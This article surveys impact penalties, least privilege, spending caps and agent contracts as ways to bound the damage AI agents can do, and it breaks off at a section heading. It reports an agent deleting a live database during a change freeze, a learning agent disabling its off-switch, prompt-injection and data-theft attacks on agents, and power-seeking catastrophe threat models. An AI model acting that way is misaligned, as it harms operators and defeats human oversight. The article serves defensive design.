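# Spending limits, least privilege and permission caps as value-free limits on what AI agents can do

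## From impact measures to limits on access and resources

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing a series of actions and carrying them out with connected tools. Companies use agents to write software, book travel and answer customers, and some of their actions cost money or are hard to reverse. Developers can try to train an agent to recognise what people would object to. They can also restrict what it is able to do, by giving it a small budget, credentials with few permissions, or an isolated environment to work in. These restrictions are value-free (or value-agnostic), meaning that they work without a model of which outcomes people find good or bad. Engineers adopted them from computer security, where they are decades older than language models. AI safety researchers came to a similar idea by asking how to keep a very capable agent from causing a disaster if nobody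 can write down everything it should avoid.

An online shop might use an agent to answer complaints. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the language model reads the message and requests a lookup of the order. This request is a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software. The shop's software runs the lookup and returns the result as text. The model then produces a call to refund £30 and another to email an apology. The model only produces text, so the refund happens only if the shop's software carries out the request, and the software can refuse. Most of the limits that engineers put on agents apply after the model makes a request and before the software carries it out.

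Such an agent might refund the wrong person because it misread an order number. It might refund everyone who complains, because refunds resolve complaints. Or it might act on a customer's message claiming that shop policy now requires a refund of all past orders. Security researchers call this last failure prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a web page, email or file for instructions. A £50 ceiling on any single refund works the same way in all these cases, because it doesn't depend on why the agent requested the refund.

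### Side effects and impact measures

Researchers worked on the theory well before language-model agents were common, mostly with simulated robots that learn by reinforcement learning. In this method, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and the program learns to collect as much reward as it can. Suppose a robot must cross a room as fast as possible and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward depends only on time, so the robot breaks the vase. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, told the podcast AXRP that a side effect is an impact on the environment that the agent's objective does not require. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would also need penalties for the lamp, the laptop and things in the next room that the designer has never seen. Banning irreversible acts would not work either, because some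 tasks require them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, compares the broken vase with an omelette, which can't be made without irreversibly breaking eggs.

An impact measure is meant to quantify how much an agent changes the world, so that designers can penalise or forbid large changes. "Change little" may be a much simpler instruction than "change nothing that people care about". Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent told to paint all cars pink. A low-impact agent would use paint rather than release self-replicating machines that keep replicating after the cars are pink, even if nobody had listed such machines as forbidden. Krakovna described this approach on the AXRP podcast as "minimalistic value alignment", though she thought that a useful measure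 probably cannot be wholly value-free.

An impact measure has to compare the world against something, and choosing that baseline is difficult. Every act disturbs every atom a little, so a crude count of affected things reaches its maximum whatever the agent does and can't distinguish between plans. Arbital points out that an agent told to cure cancer while keeping the world close to its default course might kill enough people to hold the death rate steady. Krakovna and colleagues built small test worlds to study such problems. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and a penalty for departing from the starting state can lead the agent to take the dish off the belt, since eating the sushi would also be a change. In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. If the penalty is based on a comparison with a world in which the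 agent never acted, where the vase breaks, the agent can reduce it by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes both incentives, provided that the comparison includes predicted delayed effects.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability, which compares how easily the agent can still reach each possible state of the world with how easily it could have reached that state if it had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, so breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty than breaking one.

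Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, widened the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), replaces the task reward with a reduced one:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right| \qquad \text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

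Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action being considered, and $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for the task. $R_1$ to $R_n$ are auxiliary reward functions, which represent other goals the agent might have had. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward, with later reward counting for less, that the agent could collect under auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. PENALTY adds up how much the action changes each of these totals compared with doing nothing. Dividing by SCALE, the sum of the totals after doing nothing, keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The weight $\lambda$ is zero or more, and at zero the agent follows only the task reward.

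For example, suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it stands still, and breaking the vase would reduce one of them to 4. PENALTY is then 6 and SCALE is 20. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, breaking the vase lowers the robot's reward by about 0.2. If crossing the room earns 1 and a detour reduces that by 0.01, the robot gets more reward by going around the vase.

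The auxiliary goals need not relate to what people want. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, thirty by default, and tested the method on small grids where an agent moves one square at a time and can wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a pacing person or disable its own off-switch. As few as five random goals produced cautious behaviour, which suggests that actions harmful to one goal tend to harm many. The version that learned without a model of its world still disabled the off-switch, because the penalty compared outcomes over a single step and the benefit of disabling the switch came later. When $\lambda$ exceeded 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the target ended the episode and any chance of pursuing the auxiliary goals, so the penalty cancelled the whole reward. Even in these tiny worlds, the agent needed 6,000 practice runs to learn the quantities in the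 formula.

### Blocking only catastrophes

The penalty uses absolute values, so it counts gains as well as losses. An agent that expects to be shut down could improve its prospects on almost any goal by hiding, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalise this. Alex Turner, the first author of the AUP paper, later focused on such gains. He calls the ability to achieve many different goals "power", which an agent can gain through money, extra copies of itself, or control over resources that others need. This later version penalises changes in the agent's power. The hope is that an agent that gains little power can do its job, and make ordinary mistakes, without being able to cause a catastrophe.

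This is a catastrophe-only limit, meant to rule out very large harms but not ordinary mistakes. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah endorsed this aim when commenting on Turner's work, saying that the main task should be to prevent an AI system from "intentionally" causing a catastrophe, without trying to guarantee that there are no accidents. If the shop's agent refunds the wrong customer, that is an accident, and the shop can fix it by the usual means. The limit does have to exclude a plan to take over the shop's bank account.

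Under Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, goals at odds with human interests tend to make catastrophic plans optimal because those plans gain power. An agent that only wants to make paperclips, for example, has a reason to take power from people because they control the steel and electricity it needs and can switch it off. If the conjecture is right, an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe, and nobody needs to have described human values to it. Turner also suggested setting the penalty for gaining power very high at first, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is safe if a catastrophe takes far more power than a reasonable plan, such as ten times as much. Spending limits and narrow permissions also depend on a wide gap between what ordinary work requires and what a disaster requires.

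The conjecture has acknowledged exceptions. An AI system that mismanaged a power grid could set off a nuclear war without seeking anything, and a system that seeks harm for its own sake is dangerous whether or not it uses power as a means. Turner also set aside the combined effects of many agents deployed by many people. One reader objected that the remedy does not follow from the conjecture, just as people teleported to the moon would die for lack of oxygen but would not necessarily survive if they had it. The remedy follows only if power-seeking is the only thing that makes the plans catastrophic, which is a stronger claim than the conjecture. Turner put the chance that the conjecture is true at 70%.

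Turner has since also rejected a premise of the original argument, which treated the reward function as if it specified the agent's goal. He now holds that reward shapes a system during training and need not become what the system pursues. If he is right, adding a penalty to the reward might not leave a dependable limit in a trained language-model agent. A limit in the software around the model does not depend on whether he is right.

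### Least privilege

Computer security had meanwhile accepted a more modest version of the same trade-off. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out design principles for machines that many people share. They began by acknowledging that nobody knew how to build a large general-purpose system without security flaws, and that every attempt to break into such systems had succeeded. One of their eight principles is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs. In the original wording, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in the lecture slides *Principles*, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer had published a slightly different version a year earlier, which Seamons (2017) quotes.

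Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for least privilege carries over to AI agents: it primarily "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". They added that it makes unintended or improper uses of privilege less likely, because privileged programs then interact with one another no more than they must. The rule does not require fault-free programs, because it restricts how far damage can spread when something goes wrong. A catastrophe-only limit works similarly, but least privilege sets no threshold for how large a harm must be before it matters. Two related principles guide how to apply the rule. Access should require explicit permission, so that anything the designers forgot stays closed, and the system must check every access to every object, because a permission rule does not restrict anyone who can use an unchecked route.

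Engineers who deploy an AI agent can follow the rule in several ways. A cap is a fixed limit on something countable, such as £50 per refund or forty refunds a day, and software outside the agent enforces it. A scoped credential is a key or token that permits only certain actions on certain resources, often for a short time. The shop could issue its agent one that expires after an hour and lets it read orders and create refunds but gives no access to prices. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Egress control restricts where, or how fast, data may leave an environment. The concern behind it is old too. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines "confinement" as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them.

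An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. With caps of £50 per refund and forty refunds a day, the shop's agent can give away at most £2,000 a day in refunds, if it has no other way to get at the money. The limit is the same whether the cause is a software bug, a prompt injection or the model's own bad plan. If the same agent did the same task with an administrator's key to the payment system, its blast radius could be the company's entire bank balance. The shop can work out both figures before the agent does anything, without judging how well the model behaves.

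### Penalties and caps

Impact penalties and caps both hold an agent back from doing too much, but they work quite differently. An impact penalty is a term in the agent's objective. Computing it requires estimating how well the agent could achieve many other goals after each action, and how well it could have achieved them after doing nothing. Both estimates come from a learned or supplied model of the world, so if the model is wrong, the penalty will be too. Enforcing a cap on refunds only requires keeping a running total and comparing it with the limit.

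Impact penalties and caps also differ when the stakes are high. An agent will accept a penalty if it has enough to gain, whereas a cap holds regardless of the gain. Krakovna and colleagues wanted penalties to allow this tradeoff. They wrote that a fixed constraint works well if one knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but that a general ban on irreversible change would forbid the cook from making an omelette, however much the employer wanted one. The shop's cap is similarly inflexible, since it blocks a £51 refund even when the customer is plainly owed £51.

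*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for other teams' agents, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. Penalising favours that harmed the absent team reduced harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in the test cases built around such favours, so more than half of the harm remained. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. This penalty was not value-free, because it was defined by the harm it was meant to reduce. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) applied an AUP-style penalty to language-model agents, using weaker models' scores in place of the auxiliary goals. The penalty's weight adjusts after each action to keep violations near a chosen rate. They consider this approach less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

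A limit is a cap only if it is enforced outside the agent. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only or destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the specification treats these labels as advisory. A label informs the model's choice but cannot block an action by itself, whereas a step budget ends a run after a set number of actions. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined ways to keep small agents from repeating tool calls that have just failed. It cautioned that an agent that no longer repeats failed calls is more persistent and may do more damage than one that gets stuck, and concluded that step budgets remain necessary.

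A cap is narrower than an impact penalty because it limits only the one thing it counts. The £50 ceiling on refunds does not stop the same agent from emailing one customer's address to another customer. An impact penalty is meant to respond to any large change, including kinds its designers never thought of, which is why it needs so much modelling.

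## What a cap guarantees, and how far it is free of values

The £2,000 limit on the shop's daily refunds is a simple case of an argument that applies to any cap. An agent affects the world through channels, such as refunds, emails and changes to a database, and each channel has a unit, such as a pound or an email. Suppose that software outside the agent stops it from using more than $c_i$ units of channel $i$, and that one unit can do at most $k_i$ harm. Then

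$$\text{total harm} \le \sum_i k_i c_i$$

This inequality summarizes the reasoning behind caps and is not a theorem from any one paper. An agent that uses $x_i$ units of a channel does at most $k_i x_i$ harm through it, and $x_i$ cannot exceed $c_i$, so the harm through that channel is at most $k_i c_i$. Adding these bounds across channels gives the bound on total harm. The proof does not depend on the agent's goals or on the chance that it will misbehave.

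Ordinary risk estimates do include that chance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) approximates expected harm as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times the blast radius, which it counts in records, accounts, systems or dollars. The probability grows with the length of the task. If each step has a chance $h$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in $T$ steps is $1-(1-h)^T$. When $h$ is 0.1%, this is about 10% over 100 steps and 18% over 200. The bound leaves out this probability because, like the blast radius, it assumes the worst that the agent's access allows.

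### When the bound holds

The bound depends on five conditions:

1. Every channel through which the agent can do harm has a meter.
2. The harm that one unit can do has a known ceiling.
3. The cap covers the total over all agents and all periods.
4. The cap takes effect before the action does.
5. The agent cannot gain further authority.

The bound is a sum over channels, so it fails if even one channel has no meter. If the shop's agent can also run code on a machine with internet access, it can send data out without using the email tool, and the limit on emails no longer restricts what leaves the shop. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a similar system of limits, in which every tool call passes through one gateway outside the model. The gateway checks each call against a budget and a list of forbidden combinations of actions. On 544 test cases in which an attacker tries to steal data,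 the complete list blocked every attack. When Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. The missing item was a rule, not a meter, but the result suggests how much a single gap can weaken a limit.

The ceiling on harm per unit has to be the worst case given everything else the agent can reach. An agent that has just read the customer database can do much more harm with an email than one that knows nothing confidential, even though both use the same email tool. A shop that assessed each tool separately would underestimate the ceiling.

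Caps usually cover one agent for one period, while harm adds up across agents and periods. A limit of £2,000 a day allows £730,000 a year, and ten agents with separate counters could give away ten times that. In Muruaga's system, when one agent delegates work to another, the second inherits what the first has already spent, and its ceiling can't be higher than the first's. By default each ceiling is 70% of the one before. Muruaga proves that the resources within reach never grow along such a chain of delegation. But the proof only compares positions on a single chain, so it doesn't limit what several sub-agents do side by side. Two sub-agents with separate counters and 70% each would have 140% of their parent's allowance between them. The system also keeps its record of past actions for only one session. In a test, an attack got through by reading data in one session and sending it in another,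 which Muruaga lists as a known limitation.

A cap that takes effect after the action can report an overrun but not prevent it. Muruaga's gateway updates the budget before each action runs, in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Without that precaution, two £50 refunds might arrive together when the agent has already spent £1,950. Each check would find room for one more refund, and the day's total would reach £2,050. It is worse if nothing enforces the limit at all. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on setting spending ceilings before an agent starts, describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the instruction to leave the database alone, but no software blocked the deletion. The researchers also found a defect of this kind in their own system. Everything an operator could inspect was correct,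 and they write that they could have found the problem only by asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement. They did not ask this until after they had proved their results.

A cap offers little protection if the agent can raise it, borrow another account or find a key with wider permissions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* warns that unused permissions and routes to higher privileges tend to be used during an attack, so an agent's exposure is largest when it matters most. In Muruaga's system, the agent cannot negotiate its budget, and permissions can only narrow during a session. This assumes that no attacker can compromise the gateway or forge its signatures. The bound also assumes that the agent cannot gain power, whereas attainable utility preservation tries to remove the agent's incentive to gain it.

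### The support agent's refunds and emails

Suppose the shop's support agent keeps its refund caps of £50 per refund and £2,000 a day, and may also send 500 emails a day and read one database of 40,000 customers. The bound applies very differently to these three permissions, although they look similar on a settings page.

| Channel | Daily cap | Most harm from one unit | Daily bound |
|---|---|---|---|
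| Refunds | £2,000 | £1 lost for each £1 refunded | £2,000 |
| Emails | 500 emails | disclosure of the whole database | nothing short of the whole database |
| Database reads | none | none while the data stay inside the shop | depends on the other channels |

The loss from refunds cannot exceed a fixed amount. With the £50 limit, a fraudster who controlled the agent would need at least forty transactions to steal £2,000, which gives the shop more chances to notice.

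The cap on emails gives no such protection. Forty thousand names and addresses fit into an ordinary attachment, so the first email of the day could disclose all of them, even if the shop lowered the cap from 500 emails to one. The size of the database, not the cap, limits how many records can leak, and the shop does not know in advance how much a leak would cost in fraud, fines and lost customers.

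Permission to read and permission to send are not especially dangerous alone, because an agent that can't send discloses nothing and one that can't read has little to disclose. Muruaga therefore argues for checking combinations of permissions. In a simulation that inserted a malicious tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, attempts to send data or money to an outsider succeeded in 75 to 100% of cases without the gateway, depending on the setting, and never with it.

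The shop cannot copy that rule unchanged, because a support agent has to look up an order and then write to the customer about it. Muruaga allows for such jobs by letting the declared task exempt a pair of actions, but the guarantee then covers only the pairs that remain on the list. The shop would do better to reduce the harm one email can do. It could let the agent read only the record of the customer whose complaint is open, and send only to the address on that record. If software enforces both rules, an email can disclose one person's data only to that person, and a cap on the number of emails begins to limit the harm they can do.

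### Doubts about value-free measures

Keeping a running total of refunds requires no information about what people want. Alex Turner hoped that a general impact measure could also work without that information. He reasoned that an impact measure is most useful if attempts to teach an AI system human values fail, and that a measure relying on the learned values would then fail too.

Rohin Shah doubted that this was possible. He proposed that an impact measure should by itself rule out every scenario of human extinction, while still letting an AI system do most of what people use AI for today. He considered this a weak requirement, since he would want future systems to do more, but he didn't expect any measure to meet it while remaining agnostic about values, goals, environments and the way the system represents the world. He argued that if people had cared enormously about being better than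 machines at board games, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, would have been a catastrophe. A measure that permits AlphaGo therefore seems to need some knowledge that people do not care that much. Turner answered that a low-impact agent could win at Go and leave people able to switch it off, and that actual human goals do not have the form "never lose once".

Shah later put the point as a trade-off between making a measure objective (independent of human values), safe (it prevents every catastrophe) and useful (the system still gets things done). He expected the first two to conflict strongly with the third. In one of his examples, the most an agent can gain is 1 and doing nothing earns 0. A penalty of 2 on every action is then perfectly objective and safe, but it guarantees that the agent will never act. A spending cap of zero illustrates the same point. Shah said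 he had not proved his claim, and Turner cautioned against declaring a problem impossible just because nobody has solved it yet. Turner also asked for an example of a catastrophe with low objective impact and said he had not yet seen one.

Victoria Krakovna told AXRP in 2021 that she had her own doubt about value-free measures, for which she credited Shah, and she mentioned a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and at the edge stands a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The fastest route is to run through the pool and kick the bucket in. If people only want a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the damage by dipping the bucket back into the pool. If a factory needs that exact balance of salts, the damage is hard to undo. If the water is from the last bath of someone's late husband,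 the robot can't undo it. The physical event is the same in each case, and only human preferences determine whether it was reversible in any sense that matters.

Having the robot always avoid the bucket does not solve the problem. Nearly every action is irreversible in some detail, and any action would ruin some conceivable goal, so an agent that avoided all such actions would do nothing. Turner thought the example missed his purpose, which was to stop an agent from taking power away from people, whatever happened to the bucket. Others suggested that a measure based on many possible goals would better protect water that is expensive to replace, because losing it would harm more of those goals. That could work for the factory's water, but not for the bathwater, which is precious to one person and useless for almost any other goal.

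Krakovna did not think the difficulty was fatal. A designer can build some human preferences into the measure by choosing which features of the world it tracks or how much weight each option receives. She was unsure whether this would be easier than teaching an AI system human values in general, but thought a separate term for low impact might at least be easier for people to inspect. Armstrong expected building in these preferences to be easier than teaching human values in general, because people who disagree about politics and morality would still agree that an agent should avoid smashing vases needlessly and may ignore air currents in the room. Evan Hubinger was more sceptical, arguing in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* that a measure able to fix a badly specified objective completely would have to capture nearly everything people might care about, and he did not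 see what such a measure would add.

### Value judgements in a cap

People make the value judgements beforehand, when they choose a cap's units and ceiling, and the software then only counts. This is true of permissions as well as money. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes methods that define an agent's scope of impact as the set of resources it can reach in a permission graph, a map of who may access what. Finding that set doesn't require judging what the resources are worth.

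Suppose the robot may knock over at most one bucket a day. Software can enforce this without any knowledge of what is in the buckets. To turn the count into a limit on harm, the owner of the pool must also know the most that any bucket there could be worth. If that is certainly no more than £500, the loss is at most £500 a day, and the owner doesn't have to decide whether the factory's water matters more than some other bucket worth less than that. Overestimating the maximum doesn't invalidate the limit. If the owner guesses £5,000 when the truth is £500, the bound is ten times too loose but still true. An agent that chooses its actions by ranking outcomes can be misled by an overestimate as well as an underestimate.

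The owner can still guess too low. If somebody leaves the bathwater by the pool, £500 may be far too little, and the robot's counter will not show the mistake. Somebody also has to decide which kinds of harm to consider. A shop that thought only about money would put almost no price on disclosing an address, but a customer hiding from a violent former partner would consider it a serious harm. So a cap requires value judgements, though fewer than a full account of what people want.

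Calling a loss a catastrophe requires more value judgements than capping it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a mathematical definition of catastrophe for misaligned AI. It starts from baseline value, which is how well things would go, by the designer's preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that breaks a vase falls below this baseline without causing a catastrophe, so the paper adds a second, lower reference point called orthogonal value. This is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, roughly as if none of the past human effort to improve the world had happened. The closer an outcome comes to that level, the more catastrophic it is. Both quantities are averages of the designer's true reward function, so the whole definition depends on human preferences. A refund cap can limit a loss to £2,000 without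 reference to those preferences, but it can't establish how serious the loss is. A supermarket chain would barely notice losing £2,000, while a market stall might go out of business.

Designers have to make more judgements when they combine different harms into one number. Muruaga gives each resource a score between 0 and 1, based on how many people or systems it affects (weighted 0.4 by default), how hard the damage is to reverse (0.4) and how sensitive the data are (0.2). Sending an external email scores 0.78 and a customer's personal record scores 0.72, so the email uses more of the budget. With equal weights the order reverses, to about 0.73 for the email and 0.77 for the record. Someone has to decide how much a breach of confidentiality counts against a message that can't be recalled, and measurement can't settle that. Muruaga's proof about chains of delegation holds for any scores that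 are the same for every agent, so it cannot show that the scores are sensible. The shop can avoid part of this problem by keeping one ceiling for money and another for disclosures, and accepting each separately.

Caps are not "value-neutral" in the stricter sense Hubinger uses. He calls a decision procedure neutral if it helps every goal in a given set about equally, and proposes to test this by measuring how widely the gains vary from goal to goal. A limit on refunds would seriously hinder an agent that aims to compensate customers generously, but would hardly hinder one that aims to close complaints quickly.

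Caps do not refute Shah either. He was asking about a measure that would work in any environment, whereas a cap is written for a particular one, by people who know what the tools do and can guess how much harm the worst misuse would cause. The £2,000 limit operates objectively and leaves the agent useful, but it is safe only as far as the five conditions hold. For the most serious harms, often nobody knows the ceiling per unit.

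### Blocking large benefits

An obvious objection is that a cap blocks large benefits along with large harms. Suppose a batch of 3,000 kettles turns out to be dangerous and the shop owes each buyer £30. With a cap of £2,000 a day, the agent would need 45 days to pay the £90,000 bill. The software cannot let the recall through and stop a fraud of the same size, because telling them apart requires knowing which outcomes are good and bad, and a cap doesn't use that knowledge.

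*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) acknowledges that tighter containment makes agents less capable, and describes the central challenge as finding the tightest limits that still let an agent do its task. Muruaga measured this loss of capability on simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that also contained attacks. The share of tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. Under the stricter setting, completion fell most in banking, from 68.8% to 50.0%, and by only about four points in travel. These figures reflect all of the system's checks, so the budget accounts for only some of the loss.

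However, the cap restricts only the agent, not the shop. A manager who learns about the kettles can pay the refunds directly or raise the limit for that week, so a person who has seen the case makes the value judgement. This works well when waiting does little harm, but badly when an agent has to act within seconds, such as when it controls equipment in an emergency and blocking an action can itself be disastrous.

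Caps can also make people willing to hand over more useful work. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* gives the example of Codex CLI, a coding agent that can run in a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage it can do. Without the sandbox, a careful user would have to approve its actions one at a time.

Some large benefits use very few units. Shah tentatively suggested that Turner's measure could not permit designing a robot to care for elderly people without also permitting some catastrophic plan. A cap on spending or emails would not interfere with that job, since the design is only a document, but it would not interfere with a document describing a weapon either.

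## Spending limits and resource budgets

A shop can compare a £50 refund with its agent's remaining budget before paying, because the amount is in the request. Other costs are harder to know in advance. Language model providers, for example, charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, and the number of tokens in an answer isn't known until the model finishes it. To enforce a cap before spending occurs, software sets aside the most the next action could cost and refuses the action if the budget can't cover it.

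### Reserving before spending

Suppose an agent has $1.00 left and wants to make a model call that can cost at most 30 cents. The software reserves 30 cents, leaving 70 for anything else the agent starts in the meantime, and then makes the call. If the bill comes to 12 cents, the software deducts 12 and returns the other 18 to the budget. If the agent had only 20 cents left, the software would refuse the call.

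*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies this procedure to tokens, file access, processor time and other resources, and also handles actions that fail partway. If the software can establish that an action never started, it releases the whole reservation. If a connection drops after the request has gone out, the outside service may have acted, so the system deducts the full reservation unless it has a better measurement. This can waste part of the budget but avoids undercounting. An agent with budget left still needs separate permission to act, because the budget only limits how much permitted work it can do.

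Reservations matter most when several agents share a budget, because simultaneous requests could otherwise overrun it. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) found that agents overspent an unprotected shared budget in all 30 runs, but never overspent with any of three better-coordinated versions, including an ordinary counter that only one agent could use at a time. Khan's own version uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects a program that copies a budget or uses it after handing it on, so a programmer can't introduce the fault by accident. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked just as well.

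Reserving the maximum ties up money. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times what the calls cost, so a company running 1,000 sessions a day at an average of 50 cents would spend $500 a day but reserve $3,000. Counting tokens with the model's own tokenizer brings the reservation close to the true cost, but adds between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to each call. The maximum can also be too low, because models that reason at length before answering produce hidden tokens, which providers bill for but which, according to Khan, the limit on answer length does not cover. For those models, Khan recommends using the provider's own controls on reasoning as the main limit.

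Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from the public bug reports of 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. The full collection has 110 entries, including related ones such as requests for a missing spending cap. The largest group, with 27 entries, involves loops in which an agent keeps retrying. Twelve entries concern software that had no spending cap. In the most serious case, one user lost about $2,150. The collection does not show how common overspending is, because Khan chose projects partly because they had such reports. The two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately.

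### What a budget counts

A limit per transaction stops one large mistake but not a series of small ones, since an agent with a £50 ceiling can still pay out £5,000 in a hundred payments. A limit per period caps the total for the series, but it resets when the period ends. With a cap of £2,000 per calendar day, the shop's agent could refund £2,000 just before midnight and another £2,000 just after. A limit on the total for a task is the firmest because it never resets, but somebody has to renew it whenever legitimate work uses it up.

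Some systems also set a limit for each recipient. Dakota, a payments company, requires an overall limit before anyone adds a recipient to an agent's list, because each new recipient would otherwise increase the total the agent could spend. With a limit of £500 each, twenty recipients could receive £10,000 in total without anyone having approved a higher limit.

Budgets in tokens, time and tool calls catch failures that a money budget catches late or misses. An agent waiting for a frozen website uses time but hardly any money, and one that endlessly repeats a free request uses up tool calls. A money budget also requires a price for everything the agent uses. *Concordat* (2026) describes a software library that counts an agent's tokens and tool calls but has no price list, so the developer's application has to supply the dollar amounts. One early version let agents continue after the dollar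 budget ran out, until the developers fixed it.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

In late 2025 an engineering team deployed four agents to do research together. Two of them kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, and the bill came to $47,000. The system had no budget and no conditions for stopping. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, open with this case and propose that every agent should start work under a contract with seven parts:

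$$C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi)$$

$I$ specifies the inputs the agent accepts, and $O$ specifies the output it must produce and the minimum quality of that output. $S$ lists the tools and skills it may use. $R$ is the resource budget, and $T$ sets the start time and the maximum duration. $\Phi$ lists weighted success conditions, and the agent succeeds once the weights of the conditions it has met add up to at least a chosen threshold. $\Psi$ lists the events that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded, such as the budget running out or a person cancelling the job.

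The budget $R$ has several dimensions. If $b_i$ is the limit on resource $i$ and $c_i(t)$ is the amount used by time $t$, the contract requires

$$c_i(t) \le b_i \quad \text{for every resource } i$$

A contract might allow an agent 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, ten rounds of work and $5. The agent must stop when any one of these runs out, so it cannot make a fifty-first call even if it has $4 left.

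An agent that delegates work issues smaller contracts to its sub-agents. Ye and Tan require that, for every resource, the sub-agents' total use stays within the original budget $B$. One way to arrange this is to divide the budget in proportion to the expected difficulty of each job:

$$b_j = \frac{\omega_j}{\sum_k \omega_k}\,(B - B_{\text{reserve}})$$

Here $b_j$ is the share of sub-agent $j$, $\omega_j$ is the estimated complexity of its task, and $B_{\text{reserve}}$ is a buffer, typically 10 to 15% of the budget, for coordination and surprises. With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and estimated complexities of 3, 2 and 1, the sub-agents receive 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 tokens. If the first finishes after using 35,000, its remaining 10,000 go into a shared pool. A sub-agent can divide its own share by the same rule, so the original budget covers the whole tree of agents. Two sub-agents therefore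 cannot each receive 70% of their parent's allowance, as they could in Muruaga's system.

When an agent gives a sub-agent part of its budget, the software must subtract that amount from the parent agent's budget. *Concordat*'s library does this, but version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $100 could give a sub-agent minus $50 and end up with $150. The next version rejected them.

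Even a correctly divided budget limits only what each sub-agent receives. To limit what a sub-agent uses, the software has to stop it before it exceeds its share. Ye and Tan's software gets a model call's token count only after the call has finished, so it can prevent the next call but not the one that goes over the limit.

### How the contracts performed

Ye and Tan tested the contracts in four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models. In the largest, one agent wrote code while another tested it and asked for revisions. The agents attempted each of 70 programming problems twice, once with no token limit and up to six rounds, and once under a contract that gave them 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds and regular updates on how many tokens remained. The contract reduced average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461, and made the variance in use 525 times lower. The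 agents solved 52.9% of the problems under the contract and 60.0% without it. This difference of five problems was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

The token budget probably contributed little to this saving. The variance in token use under the contract was too low for any of those runs to have come near 50,000 tokens. The limit on rounds, a limit of six model calls or the updates must have kept use down, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

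Another experiment tested dividing a budget among three agents on 50 research topics. One agent gathered information, a second analysed it and a third wrote the report. The agents' allowances never added up to more than the total budget, but in one trial an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. If the other two had received and used the remaining 60,000 of a 100,000-token budget, total use would have reached 116,000. The variance in report quality was 26.7 times lower under contracts, but a single disastrous run without a contract explains most of that difference. Excluding that run, the variance was 1.4 times lower.

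The remaining experiments tested how limits affect quality. On 24 exercises in writing messages during a crisis, agents with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds used 23% fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without limits kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while agents with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning solved 86%. Under the shorter limit, 26% of attempts ran out of time, which would account for most of the failures.

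### A maximum price signed by the user

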